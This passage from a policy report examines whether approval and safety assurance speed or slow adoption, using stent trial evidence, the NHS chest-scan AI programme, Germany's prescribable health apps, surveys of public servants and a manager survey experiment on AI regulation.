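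The simple comparison is only suggestive. A gap in growth this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The stents in trials were also better on average from the start, though doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups. Grennan and Town therefore repeated the comparison with stents that had similar early sales, and found the same pattern. They also looked at the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, for which the two regions had similar rules, and found no sign that buyers were learning from trials. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because companies active in America were simply better at selling.

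One study found no jump in European sales of a stent when the FDA approved it or when its trial ended. Trial results had been coming out at conferences and in journals all along, so heart specialists may have learned nothing new from the approval. The evidence seems to have mattered to them, but the official decision based on it had no visible further effect. Buyers who don't follow the research could react differently.

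More evidence didn't always help sales. Early results for a stent called CoStar were promising, but its full American trial found it less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed. If we judged testing by adoption alone, we would count this as a failure, although the trial steered patients towards better treatment.

### How much delay was worth it?

To weigh the benefits of testing against its costs, Grennan and Town built a model in which doctors dislike uncertainty and learn from trials. In simplified form, the uncertainty left after T months of extra trials is

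σ²(T) = 1 / (1/σ₀² + T/s²)

Here σ₀² is the uncertainty about a stent's quality when it meets Europe's requirements, and s² measures how noisy one month of trial results is. Each month adds the same amount to the denominator, so early months reduce uncertainty more than later ones. The table gives the model's estimates if every stent had the same amount of testing, holding prices and the set of available stents fixed.

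| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall from what doctors expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 per stent |
| European requirement | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 more months | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 more months | 27.9% | $348 |
| 18 more months | 29.0% | $292 |
| 30 more months | 30.3% | $221 |

This is an estimate of approval's effect as a signal, apart from its effect as a legal requirement. Going from no testing to the level Europe requires nearly doubles use, but this is the least certain estimate because every stent in the data had met at least the European requirement. Eighteen more months of trials raise use by only five percentage points.

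Grennan and Town then accounted for the downsides of longer trials, which delay every new stent and cost an estimated $1.6 million a month. That expense may drive some companies out of the market. They found that the best policy was to require 16 to 17 months of trials beyond Europe's level. This would have raised the total benefit to patients and companies by 3.9% if expensive trials deterred some companies, and by 6.3% if they only caused delay. The actual American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

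Europe would have gained less from stricter rules than these figures imply, between 1.0% and 2.7%, because it was already benefiting from evidence from American trials. If the US had dropped its extra requirements, Europe would have lost 6.4%. Strict approval requirements in one place can thus provide evidence to buyers elsewhere without making them wait for that approval.

The best policy in this model maximises benefit, not the number of stents used or how quickly they are adopted. Stenting was about as common in the US as in Europe throughout. The American rules clearly affected which stents patients got and how soon, but there is no sign that they reduced how many patients got one.

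The best length of testing depends heavily on the product, so the 16-month figure should not be applied to AI. If stents had varied half as much in quality, almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile. If trials had cost five times as much and this had deterred companies, the best amount would have been zero. If each month of trials had been five times as informative, the best length would have fallen to between 9 and 11 months and the gain would have more than doubled. Testing AI on stored scans takes far less time than following patients for a year, so a short, strict test of accuracy could be worth more than a long delay. Finding out whether the AI improves patients' health would still take time.

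In the model, earlier access is also better if buyers can learn from ordinary use. Stent buyers learned almost nothing this way because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If such records had been as informative as trials, extra testing before sale would have been unnecessary and the total gain could have reached 18%. AI software can record every output automatically, which should make monitoring cheaper. But hospitals would also have to record whether each output was right, and a software update could make earlier results out of date.

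### How far the findings apply to public hospitals

Most US hospitals are private, and the claims study didn't separate them from public ones. Its main lesson is that a cleared product may go unused if nobody pays for it. That also applies to a public hospital with a fixed budget, which may not bill for each scan but still has to find money for the software.

Bergman and colleagues found that hospitals owned by a state, county or city were 27% less likely than non-profit hospitals to have a doctor who had received a payment from a supplier. For-profit hospitals were also 27% less likely, so public ownership may not be the reason. If these ties to suppliers help AI spread, public hospitals will tend to adopt it later than non-profit ones, even when the same products are available to both.

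The stent results may apply better to public institutions, because many hospitals in the five European countries are public and regional authorities often negotiate their prices. But heart specialists chose the stents, and they followed the research and had no financial gain from choosing one brand over another. A procurement committee buying AI for a whole hospital is less likely to read trial results as they appear, and may rely more on an official approval. Many public hospitals also repeat checks on products that a regulator has already approved, which adds a delay that can't be measured from insurance claims or stent sales.

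## What happens between approval and use in public hospitals?

In 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) funded 66 hospital trusts to use AI on chest scans and expected the first to start that December. By November 2024, only 24 were using it. Repeated safety and data-protection checks caused some of the delay, but in the three groups of hospitals with published dates, more than half of the delay came before anyone signed a contract. Germany avoids most of these steps by letting doctors prescribe approved health apps at insurers' expense. Use of those apps rose 63% in 2025, but about a third of the apps that finished a trial period were never shown to help patients.

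### The chest-scan programme

The AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups of NHS trusts that work together on scanning. Each trust is a public organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The AI tools look for signs of lung cancer and other conditions in chest X-rays or CT scans, and most networks also wanted them to move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Staff had to read each scan themselves before looking at the AI's result.

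A team led by University College London studied the programme as it unfolded in ten of the 12 networks, looking more closely at six trusts (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*). Between March and September 2024, they held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They found which steps took time and what staff thought the causes were. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how fast the trusts would have moved with fewer checks. One of the two missing networks was having serious trouble with its rollout, so the sample may make the process look smoother than it was.

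### From national approval to a signed contract

By August 2025, Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester was using an Annalise.ai tool that the fund had paid for, according to NHS England's *Artificial intelligence and mobile screening services improving lung cancer care* (2025). Ramsay and colleagues don't name suppliers, but they describe the steps such a tool had to go through.

The supplier first had to join a national purchasing list by showing that it complied with rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Every network relied on this one check. But like FDA clearance, the check couldn't help buyers choose between the products that had passed.

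Each network therefore ran its own competition. The networks received an average of 6.6 bids each, so their panels of doctors, IT staff and managers read about 66 bids from 16 suppliers, and about four panels assessed each supplier. Some panel members doubted they could tell the bids apart. Several said suppliers had sent too much technical material, which made it easier to miss something important, and few bids explained how the tool would connect to local computers.

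The networks chose only two of the 16 suppliers. If those two were clearly the best, a single national competition would have saved a lot of work. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, suggest that the NHS consider one. But a national competition would also spread a bad choice to every hospital. Maiter and colleagues found that commercial products for detecting lung cancer on X-rays often flagged different patients, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*.

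Contracts then took longer than planned. Losing suppliers asked for feedback, disputed the decisions and in some cases brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts. In some networks, one trust negotiated a contract that the rest had agreed to adopt, while in other networks every trust handled its own. Ramsay and colleagues estimate that these contracting arrangements added several weeks.

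### Checks in each hospital

After the contract, each trust had to approve the tool's safety and its use of patient data. Staff prepared a data-protection assessment, instructions for using the tool, and a hazard log, which lists ways the tool could harm a patient and how to prevent that harm. A network couldn't prepare these documents once for all its trusts, because the trusts used different templates and many would not or could not process anyone else's. Some committees met rarely, so finished documents waited for the next meeting. One trust's safety officer avoided this wait by joining a project meeting and going through the hazards there.

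Some local checks found problems that a national approval could not have found. At one site, the hazard assessment identified a risk that untrained staff would use the AI, because the hospital didn't control individual access to its scan system. The hospital decided to keep a log of trained staff, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. Hospitals with similar patients and scanners can share evidence of how often a tool misses tumours, but each hospital has to check for itself who can access its computers. A trust that rejects another's paperwork because of its format has to do both kinds of work itself.

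Installation was also repetitive because the tool had to work with each trust's radiology management and image storage software, which differed between trusts. One network had already moved all its trusts to the same systems, so it could do much of this work once. Another used the programme to start the same change, which delayed its AI installation but should make the next product easier to install.

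Trusts then tested the tool on old scans. Some also ran it in "shadow mode", in which it processes new scans but nobody uses the results to treat patients. Finally, in eight of the ten networks, selected staff learned to use the tool and then trained their colleagues.

| Step | Evidence or work needed | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the purchasing list | Proof of compliance with national rules | Once for the whole programme |
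| Choosing a supplier | Scores for quality, price and other criteria | Once per network |
| Signing a contract | Legal terms | Once per network or once per trust |
| Local approval | Hazard log and data-protection assessment | Once per trust |
| Installation | Connections to local systems, tests on scans | Usually once per trust |
| Training | Records of who has learned to use the tool | Once per trust |

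### How much of the delay came from the checks?

NHS England planned for contracts in November 2023 and first use in December. Ramsay and colleagues give actual dates for three networks, which make it possible to divide the delay roughly into stages.

| Network | Contract signed | Contract delay | First trust using the tool | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | 4 months | September 2024 | 9 months |
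| Second | September 2024 | 10 months | January 2025 | 13 months |
| Third | May 2024 | 6 months | July 2024 | 7 months |

The delays totalled 29 months, counting to the first trust to start in each network, and 20 of those months came before the contracts. Local safety and data approvals came mainly after the contracts, so they can account for little more than the remaining nine months, or three per network. Installation, testing and training also took up part of that time. However, the first trust to start in each network was probably the best prepared. Counting to the last trust instead, the delays totalled 37 months, 17 of them after the contracts.

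This split is only approximate. The panels were already reading evidence about safety and quality before the contracts were signed, so some of the earlier delay also came from assurance. The plan also allowed about one month between signing a contract and using AI on patients. That was never realistic, so part of the delay is time that an ordinary hospital project would have taken anyway.

Staff blamed repeated approvals, incompatible computers, contract disputes, and colleagues who were too busy to help, especially in winter. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments*, a separate study of English hospitals, found similar complaints about fragmented regulation and unclear governance. Nobody seems to have recorded how many days each cause added.

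The causes also made each other worse. In trusts without a dedicated project manager, doctors and IT staff had to arrange meetings and chase committees for approval on top of their normal jobs. In the later phase of the evaluation, Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) found that putting non-specialists in charge sometimes delayed the start of use. The same safety check can therefore take much longer in an understaffed hospital, and hiring a project manager could speed it up without weakening it.

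Before receiving the money, trusts also had to report how their chest-scan services were performing without AI, a requirement unrelated to safety. Seven of the ten networks struggled because the figures were spread across several computer systems. Collecting them took staff time, but without them nobody could measure whether the AI had helped.

### Use grew before proof of benefit

Ramsay and colleagues' last count, in June 2025, found 43 of the 66 trusts using the tools. In July 2026 Rob Dale, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, put the number at 64 and said that AI was supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World. The 64 may be the number of trusts in the programme rather than the number using the tools, since NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* also gives 64 as the number of trusts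 the fund was meant to cover. The share of X-rays is better evidence of regular use.

The best evidence on benefits arrived after most of these trusts had started. In March 2026 UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, announced the results of LungIMPACT, a randomized trial that covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five trusts. When AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, the typical wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the typical time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients were still waiting for CT scans and clinic appointments. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays requested by family doctors.

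Three months later, ministers announced £20 million to take this "proven technology" to every trust in England by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* says radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight previously for the most complex cases. Ramsay and colleagues had warned about such comparisons because some networks changed how they reported scans while preparing for AI, and these changes were already reducing turnaround times before the AI was switched on.

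LungIMPACT tested the tools only for reordering X-rays, so they could still help in other ways, such as by catching cancers that radiologists miss. Staff valued them as a second check. The evaluation's economists found that costs fell slightly overall but the gain in patients' health was negligible. Hospitals still adopted the tools, and the government still paid for more, without proven benefit to patients. The heart specialists who chose stents seem to have responded more to trial results than the officials who funded this programme did.

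### Letting one hospital rely on another's checks

In July 2025 the government announced "innovator passports", which would let a supplier complete one assessment that the whole NHS accepts. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, complained that suppliers were "repeatedly asked for the same data in different formats by different trusts", according to Wired-Gov's *'Innovator passports' set to accelerate cutting-edge NHS care*. Hospitals would find the results on a website called MedTech Compass.

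ABHI, a health technology trade association that had lobbied for the idea, described the scheme that month as being at "an early development phase", with work planned over the next two years. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether passports speed adoption.

The chest-scan programme suggests that the gain from a passport could be modest. A passport could replace some of the repeated paperwork after a contract, but it would not settle disputes with losing bidders or connect a tool to old software. Healthcare Management's *Innovator passports to fast-track technology in 10-Year Health Plan* also warned that hospitals' uneven digital maturity would limit their use of pre-approved products.

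Trusts would also have to accept the passport. NHS England expected trusts that were further ahead in the chest-scan programme to share their documents, and Dale believes this made deployment faster. It probably saved people from writing each document from scratch. But many trusts still insisted on their own forms and made their own approval decisions.

The NHS could test passports by recording when each trust signs a contract, approves a product and starts using it. If passports work, the time between contract and approval should fall for products with a passport, but not for similar products without one. If installation time also fell, that would suggest something else had changed.

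### Germany's apps on prescription

Germany combines national approval with guaranteed payment. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA, and patients can request them directly from their insurers. A federal agency reviews each app's data protection, technical quality and evidence within three months. Public health insurers must pay for the apps the agency approves. A low-risk app can get provisional approval for 12 months, or at most 24, while its maker gathers evidence that it helps patients.

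GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of these insurers, counted 1.9 million prescriptions and insurer approvals by the end of 2025, of which patients activated 82%. Oviva's obesity app accounted for 306,700 of the 694,928 activations in 2025, according to the company's press release *Neuer GKV-Bericht* (2026). The insurers attribute unusually high use of some apps partly to heavy marketing and to services that help customers get a prescription. They pay for the apps, so they have an interest in stressing such problems. BVMed, a manufacturers' association, objects in its reply, *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025*, that the insurers focus on spending and should have included the views of patients and doctors.

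The German figures can't show that an NHS-style tool would spread faster with guaranteed payment. Patients can use an app without a hospital having to buy it, connect it to a scanner or train staff, and apps on the list don't have to use AI. Germany also removed several obstacles at once, so nobody can tell how much of the growth came from payment rather than the lack of local checks.

The trial period provides rare evidence of the effects of admitting products before they have proof. Only 14 of the 74 apps had proof of benefit when they joined the list. Of the other 60, 34 later earned a permanent place, 16 lost theirs because they couldn't show a benefit, and 10 were still on trial at the end of 2025. Among the 50 with a final result, 32% failed. Requiring proof first would have kept those 16 apps away from patients, but it would also have delayed the 34 that succeeded.

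Early access was expensive too. Makers set their own price for the first year, which averaged €544 in the latest figures, while the average negotiated price was €227. Insurers can reclaim some of the difference later, but some makers have become insolvent before paying it back.

These records could also show whether doctors respond to proof. The insurers publish the number of prescriptions for each app and list the apps that moved from trial to permanent status. If proof matters to doctors, prescriptions for an app should grow faster after that move than prescriptions for similar apps still on trial. But activation doesn't show that a patient kept using an app. Under a draft regulation, makers would start reporting in April 2027 how long and how often patients use their apps.

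## What do public servants say holds AI back?

Staff in the NHS chest-scan programme blamed their delays on repeated approvals, incompatible computers and busy colleagues. Public servants elsewhere give similar answers. In the most complete survey of public servants, which covered British government bodies, respondents most often blamed shortages of skills and money. Unclear rules were the most common complaint about rules and safety, ahead of doubts about whether AI was accurate or secure. But respondents could not choose overly strict rules as an answer, and no survey can show that fixing the problems people name would speed up adoption.

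### The main surveys

The British results come from the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The office, which audits UK public spending, surveyed 89 large government bodies in autumn 2023, and 87 replied.

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports officials' views on the challenges of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It counts how many of 12 US agencies raised each challenge. GAO chose agencies that had already reported using the technology or planning to, so the results exclude agencies that were doing neither. Some agencies may also have had a problem without mentioning it.

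InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains American public servants, surveyed a much larger group of people before they took a course. Of the 106,300 respondents, 51% had never used generative AI (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). People who sign up for training may well have less experience than their colleagues. The figure also combines replies from two years in which AI spread quickly, so it probably overstates how many public servants were still new to it by the end of that period.

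The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, studied 200 government uses of AI for *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. The common obstacles it identified come from that study, not from a poll of staff.

Companies paid for two of the other studies. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) announced the results of a Google-sponsored poll by the research company Public First. Over 70% of the public servants polled used AI, but only 18% thought governments were using it effectively. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the software company Salesforce funded and developed BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) in collaboration with the Centre for Public Impact. One of the BCG authors is also the Centre's chair for Australia and New Zealand. O'Sullivan's *Using it, not trusting it* (2026) reports a poll of 130 public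 sector staff by the Scottish technology publication Futurescot.

| Study | Date | Who took part | Who ran or paid for it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office | Autumn 2023 | 87 government bodies | UK public spending auditor | Whether respondents agreed that each of 13 things was a barrier |
| GAO | June 2024 to July 2025 | Officials at 12 agencies | Auditor for the US Congress | What challenges agencies faced with generative AI |
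| OECD | Published in 2025 | No poll; 200 uses of AI | Intergovernmental organisation | What obstacles analysts found |
| InnovateUS | June 2024 to May 2026 | 106,300 replies from people about to take a course | Non-profit training provider | Whether people had used generative AI and, if not, why |
| Public First | Published in 2026 | 3,335 public servants in ten countries | Google | Enthusiasm, confidence, approved tools and guidance |
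| BCG | Published in 2026 | About 20 officials, regulators, suppliers and experts in ten countries | BCG and Salesforce | How AI assurance works in practice |
| Futurescot | Published in November 2026 | 130 Scottish staff | Futurescot | Use of AI, trust in it and views on rules |

Google and Salesforce sell AI to governments, and BCG sells advice on using it, so all three would gain if governments loosened their checks. InnovateUS provides training, so it has an interest in finding that people need training.

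The British survey has no such sponsor, but it dates from autumn 2023, when only 37% of the bodies surveyed had deployed any AI. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that a 2026 survey of 30 UK departments, apparently by a public relations firm, found that all of them used it. Bodies that have moved from planning their first AI project to running several may now have different complaints.

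The wording of a question also affects how important public trust appears. Only 43% of the British bodies agreed that a lack of public trust was a barrier, but 67% said it was very important for central government to help foster that trust.

### Three complaints that surveys merge

Suppose an official wants to use AI to summarise benefit claims. If the rules are too strict, the official knows the tool needs a nine-month privacy review. If the rules are unclear, the privacy, legal and technology teams disagree about whether it needs a review at all. If there is too little proof, the official is free to use the tool but doesn't know how often it leaves out something important. A shorter review would help in the first situation, a plain answer in the second and a good test in the third.

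GAO's best-known figure counts strict rules and unclear rules together. In its summary, officials at 10 of the 12 agencies said existing federal policy could present obstacles to adoption, but the full report says that policy "may not account for or could present obstacles to" adoption. Officials have to guess how to apply a policy that doesn't account for AI, but a policy can be clear and still present an obstacle. GAO also meant policies on cybersecurity, privacy and buying technology in general, not just requirements to prove that AI is safe.

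The OECD chapter *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* similarly lists "inflexible or ambiguous regulation" as a single challenge. Public First's index combines clear guidance from leaders with the availability of approved tools, so a low score could reflect unclear guidance or a lack of approved tools.

Some of the more specific answers do fit one complaint or another.

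| Study | Rules too strict | Rules unclear | Too little proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office (87 bodies) | No direct question | Legal liability 67%, lack of guidance 49% | Inaccurate outputs 57%, security and privacy risks 56% |
| GAO (12 agencies) | Data security rules 5, waits for FedRAMP 3 | Trouble keeping policies on use up to date 6 | Bias or false outputs 5 |
| InnovateUS (non-users) | No figure | Unsure whether they were allowed to use AI 19% | No figure |

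Unclear rules are the most commonly reported of the three, but the lead is small. In the British survey, about nine more bodies reported legal uncertainty than worries about accuracy, and in GAO's review unclear rules lead by one agency. The British survey also gave bodies no way to say that approval took too long or demanded too much. The closest option was difficulty in procuring AI, which 31% called a barrier and 32% said was not one.

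Other complaints were more common than any of these three. In the British survey, 70% of bodies blamed difficulty in hiring or keeping people with AI skills, and 70% a lack of funding. Among InnovateUS's non-users, 28% said AI wasn't relevant to their job and 23% didn't know how to use it, compared with 19% who were unsure whether they were allowed to.

### Rules that are too strict

Complaints about strict rules are evidence of a negative gate effect. Officials at five agencies told GAO that data security requirements might prevent them from doing generative AI research in some areas of their work. Three agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, reported delays in buying AI products because of the time FedRAMP authorizations took. GAO finished collecting these views in July 2025, so some may describe waits that FedRAMP has since shortened.

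Agencies also impose some of the limits themselves. All 12 restricted the use of generative AI in some way. GSA and the Department of Homeland Security, for example, allowed staff to use commercial tools only with public information. Faster central approval wouldn't remove a restriction like that unless it led the agency to change its own policy.

Vague rules can also lead to too much scrutiny. BCG reports that reviewers who are unsure what AI can do tend to classify generative AI as high risk by default. In one case, a national process rated a proposed use as medium risk, but the agency's own framework rated it high risk and required much heavier checks. A senior German official complained of "exquisitely governing very basic, low-risk AI use cases". Pahlka described the same pattern in US information security, where officials who feared blame applied every optional control.

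An official stuck in such a process could honestly say in a survey that the rules were too strict, even if the people who wrote them never meant low-risk tools to go through it. In that case, governments could speed up adoption by saying which tools are exempt, without weakening the checks on dangerous ones.

### Rules that are unclear

The most common complaint about rules in the British survey was uncertainty about who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. But few of the German managers in Artinger's survey saw legal consequences as an important reason for their defensive decisions. The results may differ because the British respondents answered for whole organisations, which people can sue even when no single official is at risk.

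If the non-users at InnovateUS are the same 51% who had never tried generative AI, about 10% of all respondents were non-users who were unsure whether they were allowed to use it. Their employers could easily tell this sizeable group what is allowed. But some would learn that they aren't allowed to use it, so clearer rules can reduce use as well as increase it.

Agencies may need to keep revising their AI policies. Eleven of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed had guidelines on the appropriate use of generative AI, but six struggled to keep their policies current. GSA officials said new developments could outpace their ability to update policies.

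BCG's interviews include cases where nobody had decided how much evidence was enough. One public sector team built an AI assistant to sort enquiries and help staff draft replies. The prototype worked well, but the team needed overlapping approvals from privacy, legal, procurement and executive staff. No single document explained what evidence each of them wanted or who made the final decision. Another agency found 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or slightly different information.

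Suppliers had related problems. One government asked a company that runs an AI platform how another company had trained the underlying model. The platform company couldn't answer, however safe the model was. Asking the company that trained the model would have produced better evidence with less delay.

In New South Wales, Australia, the government replaced a risk assessment that could take around 40 hours with a short set of questions that gives a first rating in under 30 minutes. Suppose an agency there has 50 proposed uses of AI, of which ten are risky. Under the old process, assessing them all at 40 hours each would take 2,000 hours. If the short questions correctly identify the ten risky uses, and only those still get 40 hours each, the total falls to about 425 hours. The saving depends on the questions being accurate, and BCG gives no figures on how often the ratings are wrong or on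 whether agencies adopted more AI afterwards.

Complaints about unclear rules only partly support the claim that assurance speeds adoption. More testing won't help a supplier if officials can't say which test they would accept. A certificate could help if everyone involved accepted it as sufficient, because it would settle several arguments at once. But a memo allowing staff to use a certain chatbot could have the same effect, even if it contained no evidence that the chatbot is safe.

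### Too little proof

Officials who hold back for lack of evidence should respond when they get it, so complaints about missing proof are the best support in these surveys for a signal effect. More than half of the British bodies called inaccurate outputs a barrier, and a similar share named security and privacy risks. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* adds that US agencies have limited access to experts who can evaluate suppliers' proposals and assess how well AI systems perform. Much like Akerlof's used-car buyers, these agencies have trouble judging quality before they buy.

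However, officials who worry about false answers don't necessarily lack evidence about them. An official may know that a chatbot makes things up and have ruled it out for certain jobs for that reason. A careful test would confirm the official's view. Evidence would change the decision only if it showed that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes than the official thought, or that staff could catch them.

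Some users also trust AI too much. Defense Department and NASA officials told GAO that users who don't understand how a system produces its results can feel a false sense of certainty about them. Good evidence should make those users more cautious and reduce some kinds of use.

People can also use AI regularly without trusting it. Three quarters of the Scottish staff in Futurescot's poll used their employer's approved AI tools, and 52% did so at least weekly, but their average trust in AI was 4.5 out of 10. Nearly nine in ten distrusted it because it tends to make things up. Using AI despite this can be reasonable, because staff can check a draft letter before sending it, as doctors can with notes from AI scribes. Deep distrust may still keep some people from using AI. Another 20 respondents had approved tools but chose not to use them, and their average trust was 1.7. However, the poll is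 too small to represent Scotland's public sector, and people who never use AI have fewer chances to learn whether it deserves more trust.

### Why people may blame the wrong barrier

A real obstacle doesn't always slow a project down. Suppose a project needs a safety approval that takes six months and new data that takes eight months to prepare. If staff work on both at once, abolishing the approval would save no time, even though staff could truthfully call it a barrier. If the data work can't start until the approval arrives, abolishing the approval would save six months. A survey that asks only whether approval is a barrier would get the same answer in both cases.

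People also tend to report the obstacles they have already met. An agency that has never tried to buy AI has never waited for FedRAMP approval, so complaints about approvals could rise as adoption spreads. Eleven of the agencies GAO reviewed reported 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024, although many were only planned. Policy obstacles didn't stop that growth, but it might have been faster without them.

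Officials may also prefer explanations that don't reflect badly on their own organisation. Only 15% of the British bodies said a lack of demand from senior leaders was a barrier, but a respondent answering for the whole organisation has good reason not to blame its leaders. The 13 options also didn't include fear of taking risks, which outsiders often mention. The OECD lists risk aversion among the most widespread obstacles. The UK parliament's Public Accounts Committee also treats it as a systemic barrier, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025).

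Risk aversion is hard to interpret even when people admit to it. An official who fears blame might welcome a safety certificate as protection, or might demand more reviews before approving anything. People who want more assurance and people who want less could therefore both cite risk aversion.

Researchers can also be biased towards problems they already know how to solve. In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) uses evidence from two government offices in Brazil to argue that the main barrier was a lack of training. After staff took a course on AI, the average time to process a case fell by 18% in one office and by 50% in the other. Measuring what happened after the training is more informative than asking staff what they needed. But Gomes designed and taught the course and managed both offices. The study also had no comparison offices, and AI models were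 improving over the same period.

A better test would remove one obstacle at a time for some teams and not for others. An agency could send half its teams, chosen at random, a one-page list of what they may do with AI, and send the rest the same list three months later. If the first group used approved tools more during those three months, unclear rules had been holding teams back. To test the effect of proof of safety, an agency could give all teams access to a tool but show only some of them its safety results. Randomized survey experiments make similar comparisons using hypothetical decisions. They cost less, but the answers may not match what officials do at work.

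### Do bodies with more governance adopt more AI?

In the British survey, bodies that had gone further with AI were more likely to have a process for managing its risks. The National Audit Office counted both AI-specific processes and existing ones that explicitly covered AI.

| Stage of adoption | Bodies | With a process for AI risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deployed | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Piloting or planning | 32 | 9 | 28% |
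| No AI planned yet | 23 | 2 | 9% |

Of the 26 bodies with a risk process, 58% had deployed AI, compared with 28% of the other 61. This gap isn't strong evidence that assurance speeds adoption, partly because the National Audit Office asked whether bodies had processes "to mitigate risks associated with AI use cases". A body with no AI has little reason to say yes, so some of the gap would appear even if risk processes had no effect on adoption.

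Causation may also run the other way, with public bodies writing rules for AI because they have adopted it. Of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, 14 said they had no risk process for it, and 12 of those planned to create one. The newer survey of UK departments suggests a similar order for formal AI strategies, though a strategy isn't a safety check. In 2025, 81% of departments used AI but only 35% had a strategy. If the two figures cover the same departments, at least 46% were using AI without one. By 2026, 63% had a strategy.

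Size could produce the same pattern, because large bodies have more money and staff for both AI and risk processes. In a hypothetical example, 30 of 40 large bodies and 5 of 40 small ones have a risk process. Whether or not they have one, 80% of the large bodies and 20% of the small ones deploy AI. Overall, 25 of the 35 bodies with a process deploy AI (71%), compared with 15 of the 45 without one (33%), even though the process makes no difference to deployment.

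A further problem with surveys of individuals is that the same person reports both their workplace's rules and their own use of AI. Public First found that public servants are far more likely to use AI when their leaders clearly say it is allowed and encouraged. Permission may well increase use, but people who use AI also have more reason to learn the rules, and leaders may give clear permission because their staff already use it. Public First also found that job satisfaction was 67% in workplaces enthusiastic about AI and 36% in others. Well-run workplaces may have clearer rules, happier staff and more AI, without any one of these causing the others.

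Governance can also grow without much adoption. The *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) by the non-profit Code for America found that US states were moving quickly on AI governance and experiments but more slowly on using AI at scale. Rules are usually quicker to write than computer systems are to replace, so this gap could appear even if the rules caused no delay, though critics of assurance might blame them for it.

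The British figures are also weak evidence against those critics' view. Bodies with risk processes deployed more AI than those without. We might expect the opposite if the processes were a serious obstacle. But the bodies' size or reverse causation could be hiding a real delay.

The National Audit Office could learn much more by following up with the same bodies. In 2023, 32 of them were piloting or planning AI but had not deployed any. Nine of those had a risk process and 23 did not. The Office could check whether the nine deployed AI sooner than bodies of similar size and budget among the 23. If they did, deployment could not have prompted the risk processes, which came first.

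## Does proof of safety change minds in experiments?

Unlike surveys of public servants, experiments can test whether proof of safety changes minds, because researchers decide who sees it. In several experiments, people became more willing to use AI after seeing a certificate, but company managers planned to adopt less AI after learning about regulation. The participants were private managers and members of the public, not officials buying AI for an agency, and there is little evidence that winning the public's trust makes agencies adopt AI sooner.

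### Managers who read about AI rules

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,245 US managers that randomly varied what each read about AI. The managers worked in healthcare, transport and retail, at businesses with at least 50 employees. The fullest account of the experiment is an earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

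All of them first read that early adopters of AI were benefiting from it. About a fifth then read that managers would need to think about safety, privacy, bias and transparency, with no mention of regulation. The others read about one of four kinds of regulation:

- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, under which firms would report their AI's effects on safety, fairness and privacy to a government agency;
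- the plans of their own industry's regulator, such as the FDA for healthcare;
- existing law, under which a company can already face lawsuits if its AI harms the public or discriminates in hiring;
- a new Californian privacy law, which makes firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more. The average was about 3.4. They also divided an AI budget among six purposes. The table compares each group with the managers who read nothing about regulation, and gives the budget changes in percentage points.

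| Regulation they read about | Processes using AI | Strategy budget | Training budget | Budget for buying AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | −0.55 (16%) | +3.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 (11%) | +2.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Existing law | −0.62 (18%) | +2.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Privacy law | −0.44 (13%) | +0.4 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

All four texts lowered the managers' plans to adopt AI, although the result for industry regulators could be due to chance. The comparison group had also read about safety and bias, so the drop probably came from the mention of regulation and not just from a reminder that AI has risks.

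The shift from training and purchases to strategy is weaker evidence. None of the eight cuts in the last two columns is individually statistically significant at the 5% level. Managers' total AI budgets didn't clearly change either, so they may have meant to delay adopting AI rather than give up on it, and a question about the next year can't distinguish between the two.

### Why news of a rule isn't proof of safety

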